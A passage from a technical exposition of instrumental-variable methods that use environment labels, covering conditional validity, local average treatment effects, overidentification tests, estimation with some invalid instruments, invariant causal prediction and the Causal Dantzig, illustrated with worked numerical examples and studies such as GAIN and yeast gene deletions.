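### Validity after conditioning on covariates

A label that is invalid in the whole population may be valid among people who share certain characteristics. Let W stand for covariates that the environment cannot have affected, such as age on admission. Conditional validity requires that, among people with the same W, the mean of U is the same in every environment. The estimating equation becomes

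E[(A − E[A | W])(Y − Xb)] = 0,

which compares people across environments only after removing the part of the label that W predicts.

*A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) illustrates this with the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among people in the survey data, the chance of having won varied with household size and survey wave. Household size is plausibly related to health, and the outcome may drift between waves, so a plain comparison of winners and losers would mix these differences with the effect of insurance. Comparing winners and losers with the same household size and survey wave avoids this. In the patent example, assignment is as good as random only among examiners in the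 same specialist unit at the same time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call such variables necessary controls, as opposed to optional ones that only make the estimate more precise.

Conditioning on W accounts only for the differences that W captures. If hospitals record severity on a crude three-point scale, patients with the same score may still be sicker in one hospital than in another. The hospital must also vary among patients with the same W. If a patient's postcode determines the hospital, all patients with the same postcode went to the same hospital, and conditioning on the postcode leaves nothing to compare.

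How the covariates enter the model also matters. When effects differ between people, the usual linear adjustment has a causal interpretation only if the mean of the instrument is a linear function of the covariates. Słoczyński and colleagues re-examine a study of whether taking part in a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, makes people more likely to hold an individual retirement account. The instrument is whether the employer offers a 401(k). The estimated effect is 2.7 percentage points and statistically significant when income, family size and marital status enter linearly and age enters as a quadratic. It falls to 1.7 points and is no longer significant when the same covariates enter more flexibly.

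Conditioning can also make the assumption of a common β hold where it would otherwise fail. In California's GAIN study, a trial of a welfare-to-work programme, the average effect differed between counties. Bühlmann reports an analysis by Stefan Wager in which the effects appeared stable across counties once they were allowed to depend on participants' characteristics. The averages apparently differed because the counties had different mixes of participants.

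### When effects differ between people

Covariates rarely account for all the differences in how people respond. When they don't, a valid instrument measures the effect only among people whose behaviour it changes, as in the quarter-of-birth study, and who those people are can depend on which environments are compared. Imbens and Angrist analyse this for a binary treatment.

In a hypothetical example, three equally large sites with the same mix of people offer a training course on different terms. Nobody takes it at site 1, half the people do at site 2, and everyone does at site 3. The half who take it at site 2 gain 1.5 from the course, and the other half would gain 0.5. The mean outcome is 0.75 higher at site 2 than at site 1, and 1 higher at site 3 than at site 1.

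| Sites compared | Gap in share taking the course | Gap in mean outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three ratios are correct causal effects, but for different groups of people. Each is a local average treatment effect, the average effect among people who would take the treatment in one environment but not in the other.

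No single coefficient equalises the mean residuals here. 2SLS gives a coefficient of 1, which leaves the mean residual 0.25 higher at site 2 than at the other two sites. Yet the label is exogenous and affects the outcome only through the course, so unequal mean residuals do not prove that an instrument is invalid.

Imbens and Angrist show that, under the right conditions, an instrumental variable estimate with many environments is a weighted average of such local effects, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The weights depend on the sizes of the environments. If sites 1 and 2 each had 45% of the people and site 3 had 10%, 2SLS would give about 1.18 instead of 1, even though no one's effect had changed. If the effect were the same for everyone, changing the site sizes would not change what 2SLS estimates.

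One condition is monotonicity, which requires that between any two environments, everyone whose treatment changes must change in the same direction. Either everyone who takes the treatment at site 2 would also take it at site 3, or everyone who takes it at site 3 would also take it at site 2. This holds in the example. Researchers call people compliers if they take the treatment when the instrument encourages it and not otherwise, and defiers if they do the opposite, so monotonicity means that there are no defiers.

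A numerical example from Słoczyński and colleagues shows that defiers can reverse the sign of the estimate. A trial covers two equally large groups and makes an offer of treatment to a random half of each. In one group, the offer leads 20% to take the treatment, and they gain 1 on average. In the other, it deters 10% who would otherwise have taken the treatment and gained 4. Across both groups, the offer raises take-up by (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05 and changes the mean outcome by (0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4)/2 = −0.1. The estimate is the ratio of these, −2, although the average effect of the treatment on the people whose behaviour the offer changes is +2.

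If C and D are the shares of compliers and defiers in the population, the ratio is in general

(C × average effect on compliers − D × average effect on defiers) / (C − D).

When compliers and defiers have the same average effect, the shares cancel and defiers do not bias the estimate. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) adds that defiers distort the estimate little if they are few compared with the compliers. The risk of distortion is greatest when the two groups are of similar size, because the denominator is then close to zero, as it is when environments barely change X.

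Monotonicity is a strong assumption when the environments are people who make decisions. Imbens and Angrist imagine two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. The official's identity seems to be a valid instrument because it is probably irrelevant to how the programme affects the applicant. But monotonicity also requires the more generous official to accept everyone whom the stricter one would accept, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. The same problem arises with judges, since a more lenient judge must release every defendant whom a stricter one would release (*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, 2024).

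Data on bail decisions suggest that the assumption can matter a great deal. Using assignment to the most lenient bail judge as the instrument, Słoczyński and colleagues first obtain a standard estimate that detention before trial lengthens incarceration by about 666 days. But a judge who is lenient overall may still be harsh towards some kinds of defendant. An estimator that allows the direction of the judge's influence to differ between kinds of defendant gives about 130 days. Correcting for the bias that comes from using many instruments lowers this to between 51 and 56 days, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the drop may occur because the second estimator weights the groups differently, and so averages the effects for a different mix of defendants. This estimator also still assumes that the judge's influence runs in only one direction among defendants with the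 same recorded characteristics.

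## What data from several environments can reveal about validity

Data from several environments can expose an invalid instrument only if there are more environments than are needed to determine the coefficients. Even then, some violations of validity cannot be detected from the data, and others can look like a difference in effects.

### When some coefficient always fits

With one predictor and two environments whose means of X differ, the Wald estimate equalises the mean residuals whether or not the environment label is a valid instrument. The 2SLS coefficients do the same with p predictors and p + 1 environments, the just-identified case. Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, point out that the 2SLS residuals are then uncorrelated with the instruments by construction. Relevance remains testable,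 because the data can show whether the label shifts X, but the mean residuals carry no information about exclusion or exogeneity.

A continuous instrument such as rainfall allows a further check. Scheidegger and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the mean residual is the same at every value of the instrument. They split the sample, fit 2SLS on one part and train a machine learning method to predict its residuals from the instrument. On the other part, they test whether these predictions correlate with the residuals of a new 2SLS fit. If the predictions do, the linear model is wrong or the instrument is invalid.

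For an environment label alone, the stronger assumption adds no restriction, because a full set of dummies already requires equal mean residuals in every environment. It can add one when the data include covariates. For example, if age is a covariate, the mean residual must be the same in every hospital at every age, and two hospitals can violate this even if a coefficient equalises their overall mean residuals.

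### The overidentification test

A third environment adds a third point, which need not lie on the line through the other two. The Sargan-Hansen test, or J test, checks whether one coefficient equalises all the mean residuals, allowing for sampling error. For environment labels, Sargan's original statistic is

J = Σₑ nₑ(r̄ₑ − r̄)² / σ̂²,

where r̄ₑ is the mean residual in environment e at the 2SLS coefficient, r̄ is the mean residual in the pooled data and σ̂² is the variance of the residuals. If the instruments are valid and the residual variance is the same everywhere, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With m environments and p predictors it has m − 1 − p degrees of freedom, the number of equations left over after fitting the coefficients. Hansen's later version allows the variance to differ.

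The Anderson-Rubin statistic provides a related test that does not rely on the 2SLS estimate. For any candidate coefficient b, it compares the variation of the mean residuals between environments with the variation of the residuals within them. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, explains that in large samples its smallest value over all b, multiplied by the number of instruments, is at most a chi-squared variable with the same degrees of freedom. If even this smallest value is too large, no coefficient is compatible with equal mean residuals.

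### Violations that the test cannot detect

Suppose that three equally large environments shift the mean of X by 0, 1 and 2, and that the causal coefficient is 1. If the environments also have direct effects on Y of 0, d and 2d, the means of Y are 0, 1 + d and 2(1 + d). Plotted against the means of X, these lie exactly on a line with slope 1 + d, so the test passes even though the estimate is wrong by d. The table compares this case, for d = 0.5, to direct effects in a single environment.

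| Direct effects on Y | Means of Y | 2SLS coefficient | Mean residuals | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1.5, 3 | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 2.5 | 1.25 | 0, −0.25, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0 | Yes |

In the last row, the test rejects with enough data even though the estimate is correct. The estimate is correct because the direct effect falls on the environment with the middle mean of X, and that environment has no influence on the slope.

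Apart from a constant common to all environments, any set of direct effects is the sum of a part proportional to the shifts in X and a remainder. The proportional part biases the 2SLS coefficient but leaves the mean residuals equal. J depends only on the remainder, which makes the mean residuals unequal without biasing the coefficient. J is therefore useful as a warning only if violations usually have both parts, as in the second row. Scheidegger and colleagues credit Whitney Newey with noting in 1985 that the test has no power against some violations. With p predictors, these are all the violations whose effects a change in the p coefficients could reproduce.

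Adding environments does not help detect violations if the environments differ only in the amount of one underlying factor. In the running example, let A take many values instead of two, with a direct effect dA on earnings and an effect aA on talent. The mean of X is then (1 + a)A and the mean of Y is (1 + 3a + d)A, so all the points lie on one line whatever a and d are. This would happen across countries if they differed only in national wealth, and wealth both lengthened schooling and raised earnings by other routes. The test is more informative when environments shift X for different reasons, because their violations are then less likely to be proportional to the shifts.

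A test can also miss a detectable violation if there is too little data. Suppose the second row of the table comes from the equations of the running example, with the stated shifts in place of A. A test at the 5% level would then reject about 17% of the time with 100 people in each environment, and about 89% of the time with 1,000 in each.

### What a rejection means

Even a clear rejection can have several explanations. Means of Y of 0, 1 and 2.5 could come from a direct effect of 0.5 in the third environment. They could also come from a valid label if the causal coefficient were 1 in the first two environments and 1.25 in the third, or if the effect of X were nonlinear, with the second unit of X raising Y more than the first.

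Differences between people can have the same result, as in the earlier example of a training course at three sites. Kang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments* (2014) that apparent direct effects can arise when people choose their level of X based on how much they expect to gain from it.

We also cannot tell from the residuals which environment has the direct effect, because when three points do not lie on one line, any of them could be the one out of place. In the second row of the table, for example, the middle environment has the unusual mean residual, but the direct effect is in the third.

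### Different averages in the GAIN study

Randomisation within each environment can separate direct effects from differences in the effect of X. California's GAIN study, mentioned earlier, is an example. The programme began in the late 1980s, and the research organisation MDRC evaluated it with a randomised experiment in six counties (*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, 2022). Participants received vocational training, help with job search, and classes such as English as a second language. The evaluators randomised separately in each county (*Approximate Residual Balancing*, 2016).

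*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) reports that the share of people assigned to the programme ranged from 50% to 86% across counties. The outcome was income averaged over nine years, and its mean in the control group ranged from 0.64 to 1.04 in the study's units. Because assignment was random, these means estimate what everyone in each county would have earned without the programme. Differences of that size would make county an invalid instrument, but comparing the two groups within a county removes these differences and estimates the programme's average effect there.

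The analysis described earlier, in which these average effects differed between counties but the conditional effects appeared stable, comes from *Comment* (Wager, 2021), part of a discussion of Bühlmann's work on invariance.

In an example from *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023), the effect of a treatment on a person with characteristic x is 1 + x in every environment, although other influences on the outcome change. If x averages 0 in one county and 1 in another, the average effects are 1 and 2. Given enough data, a test would reject the hypothesis that the average effects are equal, even though the same rule determines each person's effect in both counties.

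In his reply, Bühlmann writes this as a structural model. Treated and untreated outcomes each depend on participants' characteristics through a function that is the same in every county, and the county can also add an amount to the outcome. Income can then vary for reasons unrelated to the programme while the conditional effect stays fixed. Bühlmann adds that a nonlinear instrumental variable method could recover the conditional effect even without randomised treatment if the label were a valid instrument.

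To address the dispute over what a rejection means, GAIN suggests letting the effect depend on measured characteristics and checking whether the differences between environments disappear. If they do, differing populations are a plausible explanation for the rejection. This would not prove that the effects are equal, though, because estimates for narrower groups are less precise and can hide real differences. The check also fails if the relevant characteristics were not recorded.

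### Estimating the effect when some instruments are invalid

The data may still determine β when some environments are invalid and nobody knows which, provided that enough of the others agree. Much of the research on this problem is about Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. A variant is invalid if it affects the outcome through a biological pathway that bypasses the predictor. Kang, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, that used four instruments built from three variants. Later work linked one of those variants directly to body mass index, one of the study's outcomes.

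The review by Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, sets out the problem in one equation. For environment labels, choose one environment as a baseline. Let γⱼ be the gap in the mean of X between environment j and the baseline, Γⱼ the gap in the mean of Y, and πⱼ the gap in the mean of everything else that affects Y. Then

Γⱼ = βγⱼ + πⱼ.

Environment j is valid relative to the baseline if πⱼ = 0, and its ratio Γⱼ/γⱼ is then β. Otherwise the ratio is β + πⱼ/γⱼ. Comparing k other environments with the baseline gives k equations in k + 1 unknowns (β and the πⱼ), so identifying β requires a restriction on the πⱼ.

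The *majority rule* assumes that more than half of the instruments are valid. Kang, Zhang and colleagues show that this assumption determines β even if nobody knows which instruments are valid. If two values of β were each compatible with a majority of valid instruments, the two majorities would share at least one instrument. That instrument has only one ratio, so the two values must be equal. The median of the ratios is therefore a consistent estimate of β.

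*Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2016) uses the weaker *plurality rule*, which requires only that the valid instruments form the largest group with a common ratio. Two valid instruments out of five are enough if the three invalid ones all have different ratios.

In the following invented example, β is 1 and five hospitals are compared with a baseline hospital.

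| Hospital | Gap in mean X | Direct effect | Gap in mean Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |

If the six hospitals are equally large, 2SLS gives 1.76, which is wrong. The median ratio, 1.2, is also wrong because only two of the five hospitals are valid. The most common ratio is 1, which is correct. The table also shows that the majority rule fails, since no ratio is shared by more than half of the hospitals.

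Real estimates contain sampling error, so exact agreement never occurs. The procedure of Guo and colleagues handles this in four steps:

1. Estimate every γⱼ and Γⱼ, and drop the instruments whose γⱼ is not clearly different from zero.
2. For each remaining instrument j, use its ratio as a provisional value of β and calculate the direct effect that this value implies for every other instrument. Instrument j "votes" for those whose implied direct effect is within sampling error of zero.
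3. Keep the instruments with votes from more than half of the others, or, if there are none, those with the most votes.
4. Run 2SLS with these instruments and add the rejected ones as control variables.

With environment dummies, the last step amounts to running 2SLS on the baseline and the environments that passed. In the example, with unlimited data, hospitals 1 and 2 each get two votes, their own and the other's, and every other hospital gets only its own.

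The choice of baseline environment matters a great deal. With hospital 5 as the baseline, the other five have different ratios (1.8, 2, 2.33, 2.7 and 3). Three hospitals still have the same mean of everything else that affects Y, but it differs from the new baseline's. Guo and colleagues warn more generally that an instrument's validity depends on the set of instruments under consideration. An analyst can avoid the problem by trying every baseline, which is the same as looking for the largest set of points (X̄ₑ, Ȳₑ) on one line. Here that set consists of the original baseline and hospitals 1 and 2. Two points would not be enough, because any two points lie on a line.

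With several predictors, one instrument no longer gives a single ratio. Mei, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments*, extend the plurality rule by requiring that the true set of coefficients satisfy more of the instruments' equations than any other set. They also give a version of the majority rule. If any p valid instruments determine the p coefficients, a wrong set of coefficients can satisfy at most p − 1 of the valid instruments' equations, plus all the invalid instruments' equations. The true set therefore satisfies the most equations if more than (k + p − 1)/2 of the k instruments are valid. With ten instruments and three predictors, at least seven must be valid.

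Small violations of validity cause problems for all methods that select instruments. If the hospitals in the example have few records, the direct effect of 0.6 in hospital 3 may be indistinguishable from sampling error. Including that hospital moves the estimate from 1 to 1.18, and the usual confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the selection is wrong. Mei and colleagues repeat the selection many times after adding random noise to the estimates, compute a 2SLS interval for each selection and combine the intervals. They prove that the result covers the true effect at the intended rate in large samples and that its length still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

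Both rules are easier to defend for laboratory experiments than for countries or years. Most experiments in a series may act only on X, with a few exceptions that have unrelated side effects. Countries differ in so many ways that perhaps no two have exactly the same mean of everything else that affects earnings. Violations with a common source are a worse problem. If hospitals 3, 4 and 5 had direct effects of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, in proportion to their shifts in X, all three would have a ratio of 1.2. They would outnumber the valid hospitals, and both rules would give the wrong answer.

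### Bounds on the effect

An analyst who doubts that any group of environments is exactly valid can ask how much the answer changes under violations of a given size. The review by Kang and colleagues lists several methods that bound β by limiting π.

For environments, a simple version assumes that the mean of everything else that affects Y differs by at most D between any two of them. Apart from sampling error, β must then satisfy

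|(Ȳⱼ − Ȳₖ) − β(X̄ⱼ − X̄ₖ)| ≤ D

for every pair of environments. For the means of Y of 0, 1 and 2.5 in the earlier example, no β satisfies this if D is below 0.25, so the data put a lower limit on the violation, assuming a common linear effect. With D = 0.5, β can be anywhere from 1 to 1.5. The bounds also allow for violations that the J test misses. For the means 0, 1.5 and 3, which pass the test perfectly, D = 1 gives a range from 1 to 2, which includes the true value of 1.

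The analyst can assume a limit on the number of invalid instruments instead of the size of the violations. Kang and colleagues describe a method that assumes at least v instruments are valid. It considers every set of v instruments, discards the sets that fail the J test and takes the union of the confidence intervals from the rest. Lowering v shows how the conclusion depends on that assumption. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of instruments grows, since 20 instruments have 184,756 subsets of size 10.

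Assuming a bound D on the size of the violation gives a range for the causal effect even with two environments, where validity cannot be tested. The range is the Wald estimate plus or minus D divided by the gap in the mean of X, so it is narrower when the environments shift X strongly. D cannot be estimated from those two environments, but other studies sometimes suggest a value. In GAIN, the control groups' mean incomes differed by up to 0.4 between counties, which is a starting point for choosing D in a similar study that compares counties without randomising within them.

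## Other differences between environments that can identify the effect

Two-stage least squares compares only the means of X and Y across environments. If two hospitals give the same average dose of a drug, their means cannot be used to estimate its effect, however much the hospitals differ in other ways. Other methods use differences in how Y depends on X, in how much X varies, or in how the hidden confounder affects Y. Each requires something other than the mean residual to stay fixed across environments.

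### Invariance of Y given its causes

Suppose first that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Given its direct causes, Y then has the same distribution in every environment, provided that the environments leave the equation for Y alone. They may do anything to the predictors: shift them, add noise to them, hold them at a fixed value or change how they affect one another. Peters and colleagues built invariant causal prediction on this property. The analyst does not need to know what each environment did. The method has three steps:

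1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, test whether Y given that subset has the same distribution in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the predictors that all the passing subsets have in common.

A quick version of the test regresses Y on the subset in the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

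For an example without a hidden confounder, let X₁ be schooling, Y earnings and X₂ savings. All noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1, and A is again −1 or +1:

- X₁ ← A + noise
- Y ← X₁ + noise
- X₂ ← Y + noise

| Subset | Best prediction of Y | Same in both environments |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A | No |
| Schooling | X₁ | Yes |
| Savings | (2X₂ + A)/3 | No |
| Schooling and savings | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Yes |

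Savings help to predict earnings but do not cause them. The pair of schooling and savings still passes, because the environments do not change how savings arise from earnings. Schooling is the only predictor that appears in both passing subsets, so the method correctly reports it as a cause. The method does not determine the size of the effect, because the coefficient of schooling is 1 in one passing subset and 1/2 in the other, and the confidence set must cover both. A third environment that changed savings directly, for example through a tax break for savers, would make the pair fail and leave only the coefficient of 1.

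If each test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, the probability that the method selects any variable that is not a cause is also at most 5%, with no correction for the number of subsets. The set of true causes then passes its test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, it contains every predictor common to all passing subsets. If the environments are all alike, the empty subset also passes, so the method selects no variables. The main practical difficulty is the number of tests, because 20 predictors have more than a million subsets. Analysts with more predictors usually discard most of them first with a method such as the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero.

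Peters and colleagues used the method to predict which gene deletions in yeast would strongly change the activity of which other genes. The data cover 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. A separate environment for each deleted gene would be far too small to test, but environments can be merged without raising the method's error rate, although it may then miss some causes. The method reported eight links, and deletions held out of the analysis confirmed six. It made few mistakes mainly because it reported so few of the roughly nine million possible pairs of a deleted gene and an affected gene.

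### What a hidden confounder changes

In the running example, with normally distributed variables, E[Y | X, A] = 2X − A. This depends on A, so the subset containing X fails the test. The empty subset also fails because the groups have different means of Y, so the method identifies no causes of Y, even though X is one. But Y − X equals 2H plus noise, which has the same distribution in both groups.

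Peters and colleagues therefore propose a weaker test for data with hidden confounding. A subset passes if some coefficients on it give the residual the same distribution in every environment, even if the residual is correlated with X. In the running example, X passes with b = 1 and the empty subset still fails, so the method reports X. The 95% guarantee still holds, but the calculation is much harder because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, and the analyst has to search for them for every subset.

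The weaker test cannot replace missing environments. In the earlier example with two predictors, two environments could not rule out any solution of 2b₁ + b₂ = 5. If the environments shift only the means, each of these solutions gives the residual the same distribution in both. The first predictor therefore passes the test on its own with a coefficient of 2.5, and the second passes on its own with a coefficient of 5. These two subsets share no predictor, so the method returns no causes.

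Applying the original test despite hidden confounding can produce false results as well as empty ones. In *Causal Dantzig*, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) simulated two predictors with five hidden confounders. The method's confidence intervals for one coefficient contained the true value 92% of the time with 50 records in total, but only 30% of the time with 1,000, even after excluding the many runs in which the method rejected every subset. The failure of invariance is hard to detect in a small sample, and in larger samples the subsets that still pass tend to be wrong.

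Environments that act directly on Y usually lead to an empty answer. If we add 0.5A to the equation for earnings in the example with savings, all four subsets fail. 2SLS with schooling as the predictor would return 1.5 here, with no warning when there are only two environments. Peters and colleagues therefore expect a direct effect on Y to reduce power, not to create false findings. The exception is when one of the predictors marks the environment. Suppose the tax rate is a predictor and takes one distinct value in each environment. Once we condition on the tax rate, every comparison involves a single environment, so any subset that contains it passes. The method would then identify the tax rate as a cause of earnings even if the direct effect came from wage agreements.

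Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the search over subsets with the training of a model. As Schur and colleagues summarise it in their paper on outstrumental variable regression, the method learns a representation of X on which one predictor is optimal in every environment. Its usual purpose is prediction on new environments. In the simplest linear version the representation is Xb, and training penalises any b for which rescaling the prediction would reduce the error in some environment. Apart from b = 0, the penalty vanishes only if

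E[X(Y − Xb)] = 0 in every environment.

In the running example the left-hand side is 5 − 3b in both groups, so the penalty is zero at the OLS coefficient, 5/3. Giving the predictor an intercept would reveal the difference between the groups, but then no b would satisfy the requirement. Invariant risk minimisation therefore has the same difficulty with hidden confounding. At the causal coefficient, E[X(Y − X)] is the same in both groups, but it is 2 rather than zero because H affects both X and Y.

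### Changes in the variance of X

The Causal Dantzig looks for the b at which E[X(Y − Xb)] is the same in every environment, whatever its value. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that each environment only adds something to the predictors. With one predictor, this means that X in environment e is X⁰ + δᵉ. X⁰ has the same relation to the hidden confounder everywhere, and δᵉ can be a shift, extra noise or both. Let U, everything else that affects Y, have mean zero and be uncorrelated with δᵉ. At the causal coefficient the residual is U, and

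E[XU] = E[X⁰U] + E[δᵉU] = E[X⁰U].

The right-hand side does not depend on the environment. Confounding still makes X and U correlated, but by the same amount everywhere, so it cancels when we subtract one environment from another. With two environments this gives

b = (difference in E[XY]) / (difference in E[X²]).

Suppose the two groups in the running example have the same mean schooling, so X ← H + noise in both, but the noise has variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. The equation for Y stays Y ← X + 2H + noise.

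| | E[X²] | E[XY] | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 1 |

OLS is biased in both groups, though less so in the second, where talent accounts for a smaller share of the variation in schooling. The difference between the groups gives the causal coefficient, because the second group's extra variation in schooling is unrelated to talent. 2SLS cannot use these data, because both groups have the same means.

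The roles are reversed in the original running example, where the means of X are −1 and +1, E[X²] is 3 in both groups, and the Causal Dantzig reduces to 0/0. The same happens with any two environments that differ only in their means if the analyst first subtracts the average of the two environment means from X and Y, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend. The centred means are then equally far from zero, so their products cancel and the estimator uses only variances and covariances within environments.

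The Causal Dantzig can therefore recover the effect even when the label is invalid. Suppose the groups differ in the mean of X and the variance of its noise, and A also has a direct effect of 0.5 on earnings. Then 2SLS gives 1.5, but the Causal Dantzig still gives the true effect of 1, because a direct effect that changes only the mean of earnings does not change any covariance within a group.

With several predictors, the differences in E[XY] form a vector and the differences in E[X²] form a matrix, and b is the inverse of the matrix times the vector. Two environments can then be enough for any number of coefficients, whereas 2SLS needs at least one more environment than there are predictors. The Causal Dantzig instead requires every predictor to receive its own disturbance in some environment, relative to an undisturbed one. In one simulation, Rothenhäusler and colleagues drew 1,000 records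 from each of two environments. The variance of the noise in three predictors was 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The second predictor affected Y, and the other two were consequences of Y. The estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, and the true coefficients were 0, 1 and 0.

The estimator also tolerates random measurement error in X if the error has the same variance everywhere, because its contribution cancels too.

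Changes in variance matter most when the means differ little between environments. In another of these simulations, the second environment raised the mean of X by only 0.5 but tripled its variance from 2 to 6. With 100 records per environment, the average squared error was 0.01 for the Causal Dantzig and about 1,860 for the instrumental variable estimator, which occasionally divided by a number close to zero. When the second environment shifted the mean strongly, the instrumental variable estimator was more accurate in small samples, since means are easier to estimate than covariances.

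Rothenhäusler and colleagues also test the Causal Dantzig on the yeast data, with ordinary yeast as one environment and the deletions as the other. The four predictions it selected most often all corresponded to strong effects in held-out deletions. It ranked the genes differently from invariant causal prediction, whose top predictions also performed well. The Causal Dantzig assumes linear equations and additive changes, while invariant causal prediction assumes that there is no hidden confounding. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in a cell, so the test suggests that the methods' top predictions can be correct despite some misspecification.

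### When the environment replaces the causes of X

The additive assumption fails if an environment sets X instead of adding to it. Let the first group be X ← H + noise, as before, and suppose that in the second group an experimenter assigns schooling at random, with variance 4. Random assignment breaks the link with talent, so E[XU] falls from 2 to 0. E[XY] is 4 in both groups and E[X²] rises from 2 to 4, which gives

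b = (4 − 4) / (4 − 2) = 0.

The Causal Dantzig estimate of the effect of schooling is thus zero, although a plain regression on the second group alone would correctly give 1. A similar error occurs when the environment changes how strongly talent affects schooling. If the coefficient of H in the equation for X doubles in the second group, E[X²] becomes 5 and E[XY] becomes 9, so the estimate is 5/3. 2SLS works under both kinds of change, as long as the means of X differ.

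The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. A grant that lets everyone stay in school a little longer adds to schooling without changing how talent affects it. A strictly enforced leaving age overrides some people's decisions, so talent explains less of the variation in schooling. Laboratory interventions can also be of either type, since deleting a gene may remove its normal regulation along with most of its activity.

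### Combining changes in mean and variance

Long and colleagues show how closely the Causal Dantzig resembles 2SLS by writing both as moment conditions. With A coded in centred columns, the two requirements are

- 2SLS: E[A(Y − Xb)] = 0
- Causal Dantzig: E[AX(Y − Xb)] = 0

In the second line, each column of A multiplies each predictor, so q columns and p predictors give qp equations. With one predictor and one column, the solution is E[AXY]/E[AX²]. The product AX serves as the instrument, although X itself would be an invalid instrument.

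In this form, A can be continuous, so analysts do not have to cut it into categories. With more than two environments there are more equations than coefficients, and the weights that make the estimate most precise come from standard theory. Long and colleagues call the resulting estimator the generalised Causal Dantzig. They simulated three predictors and two labels, one binary and one continuous, that each changed the variance of some predictors. For the one predictor with an effect, the median width of the 95% confidence interval was 0.39 with both labels, 0.63 with the binary label alone and 3.91 with the continuous label alone. The OLS intervals were narrower still, but in 500 runs they almost never contained the true value.

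In 2012 the economist Arthur Lewbel proposed a similar idea, identifying effects from heteroscedasticity, that is, from noise whose variance changes with an observed variable. Rothenhäusler and colleagues considered his method different from the Causal Dantzig. Long and colleagues prove that the two estimators coincide when the observed variable is the environment label, there is a single predictor and no other outside regressors, and Y has no effect on X. Lewbel also treats systems in which two outcomes affect each other, but concentrates on one confounded predictor, while the Causal Dantzig handles many.

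The hybrid estimator of Long and colleagues imposes the equations of both 2SLS and the Causal Dantzig, so it can use a change in the mean, the variance or both. In their simulations it did well whether the label mainly shifted the mean or mainly changed the variance, while each of the other two estimators did well in only one of these cases. However, the hybrid requires both sets of assumptions to hold. If an environment assigns X at random, the Causal Dantzig equations are wrong and can make the hybrid estimate wrong where 2SLS alone would have been right.

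The additional equations also make it possible to test the assumptions. With one predictor and two environments, 2SLS has only one equation for one coefficient, so a J test is impossible. The hybrid estimator has two equations for that coefficient, so a J test can check whether they agree. In the example above with a direct effect of 0.5, the difference between the estimates of 1.5 and 1 would show that an assumption has failed, but not which one. The estimates can be compared only if both the mean and the variance of X change.

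### The flow cytometry data

Long and colleagues applied these estimators to measurements of 11 biochemical agents in individual cells. In one condition, 853 cells received only a general stimulation. In each of four others, 723 to 911 cells also received a reagent aimed at one agent. If a reagent affects the other agents only through its target, the experimental condition is a valid instrument for the target's total effect on each of them.

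They first compared pairs of agents, using the general condition and one other. The table gives the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect | Causal Dantzig | 2SLS | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP2 on Plcg | 1.88 (−5.46 to 9.21) | 0.42 (0.40 to 0.45) | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.45) |
| PIP2 on PIP3 | −1.44 (−8.50 to 5.62) | 0.22 (0.20 to 0.25) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) |
| MEK on RAF | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.00) | 0.60 (0.58 to 0.62) | 0.63 (0.62 to 0.65) |

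The reagent aimed at PIP2 greatly lowered its mean but had less effect on its variance. This explains the huge intervals in the first column, and probably also why an earlier analysis with the Causal Dantzig found no effects of PIP2 on other agents. 2SLS and the hybrid estimator detect both effects.

The reagent aimed at MEK changed both its mean and its variance. Long and colleagues point out that all three estimators find an effect on RAF. However, the intervals for the Causal Dantzig and 2SLS are far apart, and sampling error cannot explain a gap between 0.60 and 0.94. Either the reagent violates the assumptions of at least one of the methods or the relation is not linear. The hybrid estimator's narrow interval does not reflect this disagreement, because it is calculated on the assumption that both sets of equations are correct.

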